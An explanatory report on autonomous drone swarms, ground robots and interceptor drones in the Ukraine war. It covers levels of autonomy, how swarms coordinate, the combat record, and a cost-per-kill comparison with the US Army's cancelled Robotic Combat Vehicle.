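# Autonomous drone swarms and ground robots in war: what they cost, what stops them, and whether interceptor swarms would be stabilising

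## What are drone swarms, ground robots and interceptor drones?

Military drones are aircraft with no crew aboard. Ground robots are vehicles on tracks or wheels, usually small, which a soldier steers from somewhere safer. Neither idea is new. The French army had a remote-controlled ground vehicle in the First World War, according to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026). But the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made both everyday equipment. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Washington research institute CSIS. It has several thousand ground robots. Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, came later. Engineers are also trying to make drones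 work in swarms, groups that divide up a task without a person steering each machine.

### The machines

An attack drone carries explosives and destroys itself when it strikes. If it can circle and wait for a target, soldiers also call it a loitering munition. The main type in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot sees through its camera and flies it into a vehicle, a dugout or a single soldier. In 2022 most had 7-inch propellers. Crews then wanted heavier loads and longer flights, and CSIS reports that they came to prefer 9- or 10-inch propellers. The same frame can also drop bombs, scout or relay radio signals, depending on what the crew attaches to it.

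A Shahed-type drone is several times larger, has wings, and flies one way to a target that may be hundreds of kilometres away, such as a power station or a factory. Iran designed it, and Russia builds its own versions, called Geran, with either propellers or jet engines. Winged drones such as Russia's Molniya and Ukraine's Hornet are between the quadcopter and the Geran in size. France 24 analysed 13 videos of drone strikes posted by Ukrainian units, and nine of the strikes took place more than 80 km from the front line, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

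Most ground robots look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks. They carry ammunition, water and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Others carry a machine gun, or an explosive charge that they drive up to a position and detonate. In July 2026 the Ukrainian army dropped one armed model, the ARK-1, onto the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast, but Noone could not establish how the raid ended. Nearly all ground robots are unarmoured. Armour stops fragments and bullets but adds weight and cost, and an armoured robot begins to resemble a small tank. The best-known example is Russia's Uran-9, which has a 30 mm cannon. Such vehicles remain scarce, and the land-warfare researcher whom Noone interviewed described uncrewed tanks as a future possibility.

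An interceptor drone destroys another drone by ramming it or exploding near it. Ukrainian units often send ordinary FPV drones against slow reconnaissance drones and keep purpose-built, radar-guided interceptors for targets that fly higher. Jack Watling of the British defence institute RUSI describes this practice in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (October 2025), which draws on his visits to Ukrainian brigades, assault units and drone regiments. Ukraine's Sting, a well-known interceptor, is a bullet-shaped quadcopter fast enough to catch a propeller-driven Geran from behind.

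In round figures, many of them manufacturers' own, the machines compare like this:

| Kind | Example | Size | Range | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Quadcopter with 10-inch propellers | About half a metre across | Up to about 20 km | About 100 km/h |
| Shahed-type drone | Geran-2 | 3.5 m long, 2.5 m wingspan | Over 1,000 km | About 180 km/h |
| Ground robot, unarmoured | TerMIT (Ukraine) | Between 1 and 2 m long | About 20 km | Up to about 15 km/h |
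| Ground robot, armoured | Uran-9 (Russia) | About 5 m long, 12 tonnes | A few km by radio link | About 35 km/h on a road |
| Interceptor drone | Sting (Ukraine) | About half a metre tall | About 25 km | Over 300 km/h |

### Steps of autonomy

People use "autonomous" loosely. Ukraine has no legal definition of the word, and CSIS found that Ukrainian sources apply it to almost anything without a crew. The US Department of Defense uses a much narrower term, "autonomous weapon system", for a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. There are several levels of autonomy between manual remote control and a weapon of this kind.

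Under remote control, a person directs everything the machine does. An FPV pilot needs video with almost no delay, since a lag of two seconds would probably cause a crash. A ground robot moving at 12 to 15 km/h can tolerate that lag, so its driver can sit far behind the front, in the brigade's rear, as RUSI describes. The signal travels by radio, through a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it, or, for many Ukrainian ground robots, through Starlink satellites. Radio is the most easily disrupted, because an enemy can jam it and hills can block it. Most ground robots are still remotely controlled in 2026, partly because even good machine vision copes badly with churned-up terrain.

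The next step automates the last stretch of an attack. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and a small computer aboard the drone tracks it and steers towards it, even if the connection then fails. The Kyiv Independent likened the software to focus tracking in a digital camera. Lock-on is common. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until the summer of 2026 it was the only use of machine vision in attacks that had reached any scale.

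Sources disagree about how much lock-on, which lets a drone steer itself to the target, helps. CSIS gives a success rate of 70 to 80 percent for drones that steer themselves, against 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control. Its report draws on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest, and adds that precision "is not very high". An experienced drone commander told RUSI nearly the opposite. His pilots would never use lock-on while they still had a video feed, because it made most attacks much less effective. He made exceptions for certain types of target, and the prevailing view among operators was that lock-on is useful against things with a regular outline, such as air-defence systems, antennas and other drones. Both accounts can be true if lock-on is a fallback that works far better than leaving a drone without guidance when its pilot loses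 contact, but worse than a pilot with a clear picture.

Autonomous navigation, the oldest task given to the computer, means the machine finds its own way to a place. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were matching camera images of the ground against stored pictures in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") recounts. The equivalent unit in a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work, and Russia fits a module of this type to the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, which makes them much harder to divert by jamming satellite navigation. Long-range drones that fly themselves are therefore common in 2026. A Geran may cross half of Ukraine with nobody steering it, but a person chooses its destination before launch.

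In the last step the machine itself chooses what to hit, which remains rare. The clearest case was on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones in that attack had cameras and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contact with an operator. They also said that the drone's code showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise. This evidence comes from one of the warring parties, though American reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two such drones. Even in this case a human had a large part in the decision. According to the experts' reconstruction, reported by Meduza, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it picked an object to hit, perhaps a propane tank.

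An earlier attack involved more autonomy, if it happened as described. Drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that near Bakhmut in 2024, ten Ukrainian quadcopters with no connection to any operator attacked whatever they recognised as a target, killing a couple of soldiers and hitting a truck. His word is the only evidence, reported in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* by UNITED24 Media, an outlet with Ukrainian government backing. The Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules forbid full autonomy and require a person to verify the target, although its forces have been testing drones in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets.

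Some newer drones can reportedly select or attack targets without a pilot. A director at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the Hornet can select a target on its own once it is over Russian-held territory. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("Stopping the development is no longer possible") reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade flies the Bumblebee, a drone that can distinguish between types of target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot. There is little public evidence of how much crews let such drones do on their own in routine use.

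Most weapons labelled "autonomous" still leave the choice of target to a human. According to The Cipher Brief, most systems keep an operator "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and use autonomy for guidance and navigation. In March 2025 CSIS judged that the technology was not good enough for more. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing hardware and software already suffice, and that cheap drones in large numbers make up for mistakes, so even an error rate of 25 percent would not deter an attacker from using them. If they are right, weapons that choose their own targets are rare only because of rules and caution, which can change faster than engineering does.

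### Swarms and salvos

The drones in a swarm exchange information, so that each takes a different target and, if one misses, another attacks the same target. Drones that choose their own targets do not necessarily coordinate. The Molniya that hit the petrol station flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. This suggests they were a salvo, a group of weapons launched together without coordination. If five of them recognise the same propane tank, all five may dive at it and leave the rest of the site untouched.

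The reverse is also possible: a person can pick every target and leave the swarm to work out which drone goes where. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small Ukrainian groups, running software from the American startup Swarmer, in which the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. An interceptor swarm uses the same kind of coordination for defence. The interceptors share sensor data and divide the incoming drones among themselves, so that two do not chase one attacker while another gets through.

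### The front

These machines have widened the battlefield. Earlier in the war, the disputed ground between the armies was at most one or two kilometres wide, according to a soldier's account in War on the Rocks. By 2025, according to RUSI, Ukrainian officers were describing a contested zone usually about 15 km across, in which drones see nearly everything that moves and attack much of it. They call the next 30 km or so the middle battle area, from which drones and artillery can reach the contested zone. The middle area may well have deepened since, given how far behind the front the Hornet now strikes.

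Soldiers in the contested zone hold positions in twos and threes, under overhead cover. In a section of seven, some always watch the sky. Gun crews check for drones before they fire, and very rarely fire more than ten rounds at a time. Wounded soldiers wait for darkness and, in most units, for a ground robot, which often takes two to three hours to bring them to a medical post. Russian troops creep forward in groups of two to five behind sheets that hide their body heat. Tanks are now rarely seen. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023.

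Drones do not completely close the zone, however. RUSI notes that Ukrainian drone pilots can see far more targets than they can hit. Most FPV kills happen within 3 km of the foremost Ukrainian positions, because the pilots are also targets and have had to move back. Bad weather grounds FPVs. A tank with suitable extra protection can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable, which no small tracked robot could do.

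An army moving ammunition across those 15 km must therefore choose whether to risk a soldier, an armoured vehicle or a robot. Using a robot spares the soldier, but a cheap drone can destroy the robot, and an even cheaper interceptor drone may be able to destroy that drone.

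## How does a swarm coordinate, and how much of this happens in combat?

To act as a swarm, drones must avoid collisions, share information and divide up tasks. Engineers usually treat these as separate problems. Simple rules govern spacing and direction, a radio network carries messages, and a task-allocation method assigns each drone its job. A group can have one of these without the others. For example, drones that keep perfect formation may still all attack the same truck.

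### Spacing and direction

The rules for spacing come from the study of birds. A flock of starlings has no leader, and each bird reacts to the few nearest to it. A drone can do the same with three rules: move away from a neighbour that comes too close, turn towards the neighbours' average heading, and move towards their average position. It needs only the positions and headings of the nearest few drones, so nobody has to plan a path for the whole group.

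Engineers can tune the strength of each rule. The flock scatters if attraction is too weak and bunches up if it is too strong. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes a flock flown near Bordeaux whose alignment and attraction settings could change in mid-air. Researchers repeatedly sent an "intruder" drone at the flock's centre to test its response.

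Wind and delayed signals can still push two drones together, so some swarms add a separate collision check. Each drone works out the space it could reach in the next few moments, compares this with the space its neighbours could reach, and changes course if the two overlap. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes 140 outdoor flights using such a check, six of them by a swarm of eight. The engineers had to keep modifying the method because its success depended on how well its assumptions matched the aircraft.

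### The radio network

Drones spread over several kilometres cannot all communicate directly, so in a mesh network each drone relays messages for the others. If drone A is too far from drone C, drone B passes the message on, and if B crashes, the software looks for another route. Urgent data go first, with position updates ahead of video, according to *Drone Swarms Explained*, a guide from TacLink C2, which sells drone-control software.

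Drones in a swarm can overload their network by exchanging too much information. Eight drones form 28 pairs, but 200 form 19,900, so they cannot all share everything with each other. Ukrainian drones overloaded their network at one stage in much smaller groups, according to To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report. One remedy is for drones to exchange data only with those nearby. In *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026), five drones flew over a football field in Toulouse, and each exchanged information with only its two closest neighbours.

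### Sharing out the work

Drone swarms commonly divide tasks by auction. Suppose a unit wants to watch three places along a straight road: a bridge 2 km from the start, a crossroads at 5 km and a wood at 9 km. Drone A is above the start of the road, drone B is at 3 km and drone C is at 12 km. Each drone bids its distance to each place, and the swarm chooses the assignment with the lowest total distance.

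| | Bridge | Crossroads | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A bids | 2 km | 5 km | 9 km |
| Drone B bids | 1 km | 2 km | 6 km |
| Drone C bids | 10 km | 7 km | 3 km |

The shortest total distance is 7 km, with A flying 2 km to the bridge, B 2 km to the crossroads and C 3 km to the wood. This is the lowest total of the six possible arrangements. B is the nearest drone to the bridge, but sending it there would raise the total to 9 km, with B flying 1 km, A 5 km to the crossroads and C 3 km to the wood. Each drone broadcasts its bids, so all three can use the same nine numbers to work out the same assignment without a leader.

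If the enemy then shoots A down over the bridge, the other two stop hearing from it and, after a set interval, auction the bridge again. B, at the crossroads, bids 3 km and C, at the wood, bids 7 km, so B wins. B then flies back and forth between the bridge and the crossroads, which takes just under two minutes each way at 100 km/h. The two remaining drones still watch all three places, though they watch the bridge and the crossroads only part of the time.

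Real bids can also reflect battery charge or weapon type. Ten drones can be assigned to ten places in about 3.6 million ways, so practical software uses methods that find the best assignment, or one close to it, without checking them all.

### One computer or many

A single computer on the ground could run the same auction. Under central control, every drone reports to that computer and receives orders from it. The drones can be simple and cheap, and the computer has information from all of them, so it can find the best arrangement for the group. In February 2026 one computer kept 22,580 light-show drones in the air over the Chinese city of Hefei, according to TacLink C2. Those drones followed routes designers had drawn beforehand. A light-show drone that drifts off course lands without coordinating with its neighbours.

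Central control is vulnerable because every drone depends on its link to one computer. If a jammer cuts off one drone, the computer can give its task to another. But if the computer fails or the enemy jams its transmitter, the drones can only finish their last orders, circle, go home or land.

Distributed control runs the decision-making software on the drones themselves. Each drone needs a link to only some of the others, but it also needs its own sensors and a capable computer. *SwarmNxt* (2026) reports the computing load for an open-source design that its developers tested indoors. When four of the drones flew among obstacles using their cameras, the software used 95 percent of the graphics processor and 54 percent of the main processor. One steering calculation sometimes took 40 milliseconds instead of the intended 10, though the safety distance between the drones was large enough to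 allow for the error.

A distributed swarm loses coordination gradually when its communication links fail. In the road example, if a jammer isolates A just as the bidding starts, B and C receive nothing from A and divide the places between themselves, with B taking the bridge and C the wood. A receives nothing from them either, so it flies to the nearest place, which is also the bridge. All three drones still work, but two watch the bridge and none watches the crossroads because they no longer coordinate as one swarm.

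Some designers mix the two approaches. *Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms* (Gan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with a centre whose authority moves to other drones as the enemy destroys parts of the swarm. Others try to do without radio. The simplest way is to give each drone its own part of a common plan, which AFCEA's *Swarms and Strategy* calls a "blind ballet". This works until something happens that the planners did not foresee. Drones could also watch each other. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five drones with laser sensors stayed together and avoided collisions, indoors and outdoors, without exchanging messages. They were only navigating, however. Dividing up targets by sight alone is harder, because each drone has to guess from its neighbours' movements what they intend to attack.

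### What has flown in tests

Academic swarms are still small when the drones have to carry their own sensors and computers. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) describes a flight of 15 tiny quadcopters indoors, where cameras in the room told each one its position, and a flight of four drones outdoors with sensors and computers aboard. The method in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026) is meant for drones without satellite navigation or radio, but its three defending drones flew in a laboratory where a tracking system supplied the distances. Even the Toulouse drones, whose method allows distributed control, relied on one ground computer for all the calculations because their own hardware could not do them. Budgets explain some of this, but the experiments also suggest that adding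 drones to a swarm is easier than making each one independent.

Militaries have flown far larger groups but published far less about how they worked. In 2015 the US Naval Postgraduate School flew a swarm of 50 aircraft. One ground station controlled them, and the main constraint was a lack of onboard computing power, according to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast. Better chips arrived soon afterwards. In 2016 three American fighter jets released more than 100 small drones called Perdix, which the Defense Department credited with "collective decision-making".

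The largest recent claim comes from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which reported on 20 January 2026 on a test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) give the date in *PLA Watch*. The fullest English account is Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post's report of the broadcast. According to CCTV, the winged drones take off from several vehicles at once and switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said that the drones divide the work by "autonomous negotiation" and that under jamming they can plan their own routes and keep searching.

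CCTV is a state outlet describing its own country's weapons, and neither account of the broadcast gives the number of drones that reached their targets or the strength of the jamming. According to DroneXL (2026), the soldier commands the effect he wants and does not fly individual aircraft, so "control" means less here than it does for an FPV pilot. The figure of 200 is plausible in this sense, but it reflects the software's interface more than how well the drones cooperate.

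A second Chinese system, Atlas, appeared in state media in March 2026. One vehicle launches 48 winged drones and one command vehicle controls up to 96, according to EurAsian Times (2026). Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a state media video in which engineers at Atlas's maker, the state company CETC, say the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Without any signal, the drones could not hold an auction. They would have to watch each other or follow a plan made before launch, and a viewer could not easily tell which they were doing.

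In January 2026, drones blew up an inflatable tank at Camp Blanding, Florida, in what officials called the first American swarm demonstration to attack simulated targets, DefenseScoop reported. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had earlier run trials that mixed aircraft with ground robots. The company Shield AI planned another demonstration for the second half of 2026, in which one operator would command ten or more LUCAS drones, an American copy of the Shahed. LUCAS drones have already been used in combat, but without the swarm software.

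### What has flown in combat

Most of what the public knows about coordinated drones in the war comes from a few people, nearly all of them Ukrainian. An unnamed officer and the head of the software company Swarmer told the Wall Street Journal about Ukraine's attacks. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, described a Russian attack. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* both relay his account. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes the newest case, which involves cargo.

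| Use | Drones in a group | Who chose the target | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian attacks with Swarmer software, 2024–25 | Usually 3, at most 8 | An operator set the zone and gave the command to attack | Ukrainian officer; Swarmer's chief executive |
| Russian V2U attack on Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | 7 | Apparently the drones | Beskrestnov |
| Ukrainian cargo flights, 2026 | Not published | An operator chose the destination | Ukrainian defence ministry |

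The Ukrainian attacks are the best-documented case. The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. In a typical mission, one drone scouts a trench and maps a route for two others carrying small bombs, and the drones time the attack themselves. Three people run the mission instead of nine. Both witnesses have reasons to praise the system, but their account is easier to believe because they gave modest numbers and admitted early failures. Swarmer had tested 25 drones together and was preparing a test with more than 100.

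The Russian case is more alarming but much less certain. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May 2025, then dived at parked vehicles and people at a market. He said coloured marks on the wings helped the drones recognise one another. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that Ukraine's military intelligence says the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, but the agency did not address whether the drones cooperate. The drones could have circled at a meeting point that someone programmed before launch. The wing marks are better evidence of cooperation, since a drone has little need to recognise the others unless it adjusts to them, but the marks may serve only to prevent collisions.

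The cargo flights are closer to central control. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. They take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, and the operator flies each drone manually for the last few minutes. The ministry says that one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its deliveries within a month, but does not say how many it made before.

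Some well-known drone attacks should not be counted as swarms. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine sent 117 FPV drones against Russian bomber bases from hiding places deep inside Russia. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that the drones did not act as a collective and that the attack succeeded because of 18 months of human planning. It also finds no public evidence that the Shahed-type drones in Russia's mass raids divide targets among themselves or regroup after losses, although some decoys may relay signals for the others. The Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia were probably also a salvo rather than a coordinated swarm.

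Coordinated groups are a tiny part of the war. The largest group credibly described as coordinating in combat had eight drones, while Russia used 8,836 attack drones against Ukraine in 24 hours in early December 2026 (Katola, 2026, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*).

### Fewer pilots or no pilots

Tollast argues in his RUSI commentary that the search for fully autonomous swarms distracts armies from gains they could have now. He prefers to speak of one operator with many machines. A single team with a planning app could direct tens of long-range drones, and each could turn back or change route when it met jamming, without any collective intelligence. He says there is evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, which lack such software, are less efficient than smaller salvos. Pilots are also scarce, and Ukraine trained only about 5,000 last year.

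Others expect full autonomy soon, and events since 2025 have strengthened their case. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was sceptical in June 2025, but on 2 December 2026 Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator, and analysts suspect that Russia's recent daytime raids serve partly to train such systems. Jamming also pushes both armies towards autonomy, because a drone that doesn't need a pilot can keep working when the pilot's signal is jammed. Militarnyi judges that neither side has true swarms at scale but that both are moving towards them, Russia starting from large numbers of drones and Ukraine from good coordination.

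The two camps are partly talking about different things. The evidence from Kyiv shows fast progress on single drones that need no pilot. It does not show that hundreds of drones can divide up targets while an enemy jams them, which nobody has publicly demonstrated in combat. For now the record supports Tollast's view, because the uses with a known benefit (Swarmer's attacks and the cargo flights) need fewer pilots and leave the main decisions to people. But Ukraine already has small groups of drones that coordinate, and Russia has drones that choose targets, so drones that do both could come quickly.

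Cost may limit the use of swarms in combat more than engineering does. Swarm software makes each drone more expensive, and an attacker who launches thousands of cheap drones a day can afford to waste some on a truck that is already burning. A defender can afford less waste, so it has more reason to pay for the software.

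## How does the cost of a drone strike compare with the price of an armoured robot?

The cost per kill is the amount an attacker can expect to spend on weapons, including those that miss, to destroy one target. It is a fairer measure than the ratio people often use, which compares the price of one drone with the price of whatever it destroyed. The prices in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) give a ratio of nearly 48,000 to one. Such a ratio leaves out the drones that missed, and a ground vehicle with good armour can survive a hit that would bring down a helicopter.

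### The formula

The cost per kill depends on the price of a drone (c), the chance that a launched drone hits (p) and the number of hits needed to destroy the target (h). If one drone in ten hits, the attacker launches ten on average for each hit, or 1/p. A target that can take several hits uses up h/p drones, so:

**cost per kill = h × c / p**

If each drone costs $500 and has a one-in-ten chance of hitting, a hit costs $5,000 on average. If the target takes 12 hits, the attacker needs an average of 120 drones, which cost $60,000.

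The number of drones needed varies with luck. If one drone in ten hits, there is a 35 percent chance that the first ten all miss, and a crew that wants to be 90 percent sure of at least one hit needs 22 drones. A target that takes 12 hits is more predictable, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The attacker will need between 90 and 150 drones about two times in three.

The formula assumes that every drone has the same chance of hitting, that damage adds up, and that the attacker stops once the target is destroyed. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the formula makes improvements easy to judge. A drone that costs twice as much is worth buying only if it more than doubles the chance of a hit or more than halves the number of hits needed.

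### What FPV drones cost

A basic Ukrainian FPV drone costs about $500. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), a memoir by a former Slovak officer who spent six months with a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025, gives that figure for the materials used in one sortie. The US Army's secretary spoke of an $800 drone in May 2026, and Chiu's price of $400 is from July 2026.

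Night vision doubles the price of a drone, according to Jajcay, and so does control through 10 km of fibre-optic cable. The price of cable also fluctuates. In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry changed how it buys fibre-optic drones because component prices were swinging sharply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*.

Western armies often pay far more for attack drones. The US Marines chose two that cost much more than ordinary FPVs, and Small Wars Journal (2026) defends the choice, arguing that price is only one consideration among others such as supply and how the Marines expect to fight. The $500 figure therefore applies to an attacker who buys drones as Ukraine does.

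A mortar shell costs less than $100, as does a small bomb dropped from a reusable drone, so both are cheaper than even a $500 FPV drone. Jajcay could not remember his team striking any target beyond mortar range. But mortars are poor weapons against moving vehicles, so drones are the more relevant comparison for a moving robot.

### How often they hit

In 43 percent of sorties, Jajcay's team hit the target and the explosive went off as intended. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent. In about 10 percent the drone struck but didn't explode, and another 6 percent or so failed because of Ukrainian jamming or interference from other drones. If these categories don't overlap, flat batteries, collisions with trees and other mishaps account for the remaining 10 percent or so.

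The rate falls from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or jamming. The lower rate matters to a commander who needs a strike at a particular time, but 43 percent is the better figure for calculating the cost per kill, because a drone that stays on the ground is still available the next day. Bad weather and darkness mostly reduce the number of launches, while jamming also reduces the chance that a launched drone hits.

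Robert Brovdi, commander of the Ukrainian drone regiment Madiar's Birds, put the FPV drone hit rate at 20 to 40 percent for both armies, counting only recorded hits, in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. A rough calculation from national totals gives a similar result. Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), and the Institute for the Study of War estimates that Ukraine made close to three million FPV drones that year. Dividing strikes by drones made gives 27 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the army had not launched every drone it received, or lower, because some of the strikes came from other types of drone.

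Fibre-optic drones cannot be jammed, but reports disagree on how often they hit their targets. A Ukrainian operator told The War Zone in 2025 that a fully working one has about a 50 percent chance of hitting its target. Army Technology reported that they miss as much as 80 percent of the time. The figures may differ because the first counts only fully working drones and because pilots vary in skill. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a soldier complains of a risky trip to the front to exchange faulty fibre-optic drones for working ones. The cable can also snag, and the drone cannot easily circle or turn back.

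At a 50 percent hit rate, a $1,000 fibre-optic drone costs $2,000 per hit. An ordinary $500 drone costs about $1,160 per hit at Jajcay's figure of 43 percent, but $2,500 if jamming cuts the hit rate to 20 percent. The cable is therefore worth its price only where jamming is heavy.

Pilots and targets also affect the rate. The basic Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job instead, and even experienced pilots regularly crashed. Radio contact weakens near the ground, so a hill or tall building can protect whatever is behind it. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck. Fewer than one in ten sorties was a successful precision strike that only an FPV drone could have made. A moving, armed robot is probably much harder to hit than the typical target behind the 43 percent figure, so the calculations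 below mostly use 10 percent, a cautious choice that favours the robot.

In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article for the US Army War College, US Army colonel Davis (2025) calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 FPV drones. Davis uses the same one-in-ten success rate. At that rate, the drones would still score 13 hits, and at more than four times the missile's range. Those hits could destroy 13 unprotected trucks but may achieve much less against armour.

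### How many hits armour can take

RUSI found that well-protected tanks are still repairable after 10 to 15 FPV hits. This fits the experience of one Ukrainian platoon, which had used the same four captured Russian tanks for more than a year. Its soldiers expected two to 12 hits per operation and regularly replaced the added armour, but the tanks were still in good condition.

If it takes 12 hits to destroy a tank, Davis's 13 hits destroy only one. A single Javelin might also destroy a tank if it hits and gets through the added armour, so the drones' large cost advantage almost disappears. The drones still have greater range, and their pilots can stay under cover.

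But FPV drones do destroy tanks. Davis cites reports that they account for half of Russia's losses of the T-90, one of its most modern tanks. Ukraine counted 29,000 strikes on heavy armour in 2025, about 80 a day. Tanks had become rare at the front by that August, so many of these strikes must have been on other armoured vehicles or vehicles that drones had already hit.

An attacker can also use a bigger weapon. By November 2026, a Ukrainian battalion near Huliaipole was sending heavy winged drones, normally reserved for targets far behind the front, against single armoured vehicles, according to *To kill a Russian vehicle in one hit* (Axe, 2026). One expensive drone gives a near-certain kill where several FPVs might fail. If "near-certain" means 90 percent and the same kill would otherwise take $60,000 worth of FPVs, the heavy drone is cheaper at any price below $54,000.

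Attackers can switch to a bigger drone, so armour can't raise the cost of destroying a vehicle above the cost of using that drone, however many FPV hits the vehicle can take. But RUSI points out that bigger drones are easier to intercept, so their success rate could fall if many armies began to use them this way.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army spent years on an armoured robot, the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), and then decided it was too expensive. The Army intended the RCV to scout ahead of crewed armoured vehicles and escort them, deterring ambushes and guarding their flanks. Soldiers would control it from a nearby vehicle, and better software might later let one person control several.

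The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes three planned versions:

| Version | Weight | Main task | Attitude to losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10 tons | Scouting, with limited weapons | Expendable |
| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | Fighting light and medium armour | Should survive better than the light version |
| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | Fighting any enemy armoured vehicle | Should survive as well as a crewed vehicle |

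In 2023 the Army chose to focus on the light version, and in 2024 it replaced the family with a single vehicle on a common chassis. The software was behind schedule. After a test in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" on autonomous off-road driving.

The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle was expensive from the start. *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes* gives a total of $24.72 million for eight prototypes, or about $3.1 million each, though this also paid for design work. Textron's Ripsaw M3 won the competition in early 2025, but the Army stopped the programme that May, before it had signed a contract. An unnamed Army source said in Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* that the service still needed such robots but did not want to depend on one company and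 pay "almost $3 million per copy". *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that senators who tried to revive the programme set aside $19 million for six vehicles, or about $3.2 million each.

Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected most strongly, calling the cancellation "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. The vehicle was developed in Maine, which she represents, but she also objected on military grounds. She said at a hearing on 19 May 2026 that Ukraine had shown soldiers need autonomous machines beside them, and outside analysts thought the Army was still years from having ground robots in large numbers.

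In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Sen. Collins Questions Army Officials on Autonomous Vehicle Progress* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll replied that everything the Army buys must be "on the right end of the cost curve". If an $800 drone can easily destroy a vehicle, he said, even the United States cannot afford to keep replacing it. He also argued that an army can add autonomy later, because a company new to Army vehicles took eight days to make one drive itself. Given the problems in the 2024 test, that demonstration is weak evidence of how well the vehicle would drive in combat.

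Driscoll's remark about the $800 drone understates the cost of destroying an RCV. If one drone in ten hits and a kill takes 12 hits, the Army's opponent would need 120 drones, costing $96,000. The RCV costs $3 million, 31 times as much, so his conclusion still holds. But his argument is against a robot at that price, and Collins could accept it and still want a cheaper one.

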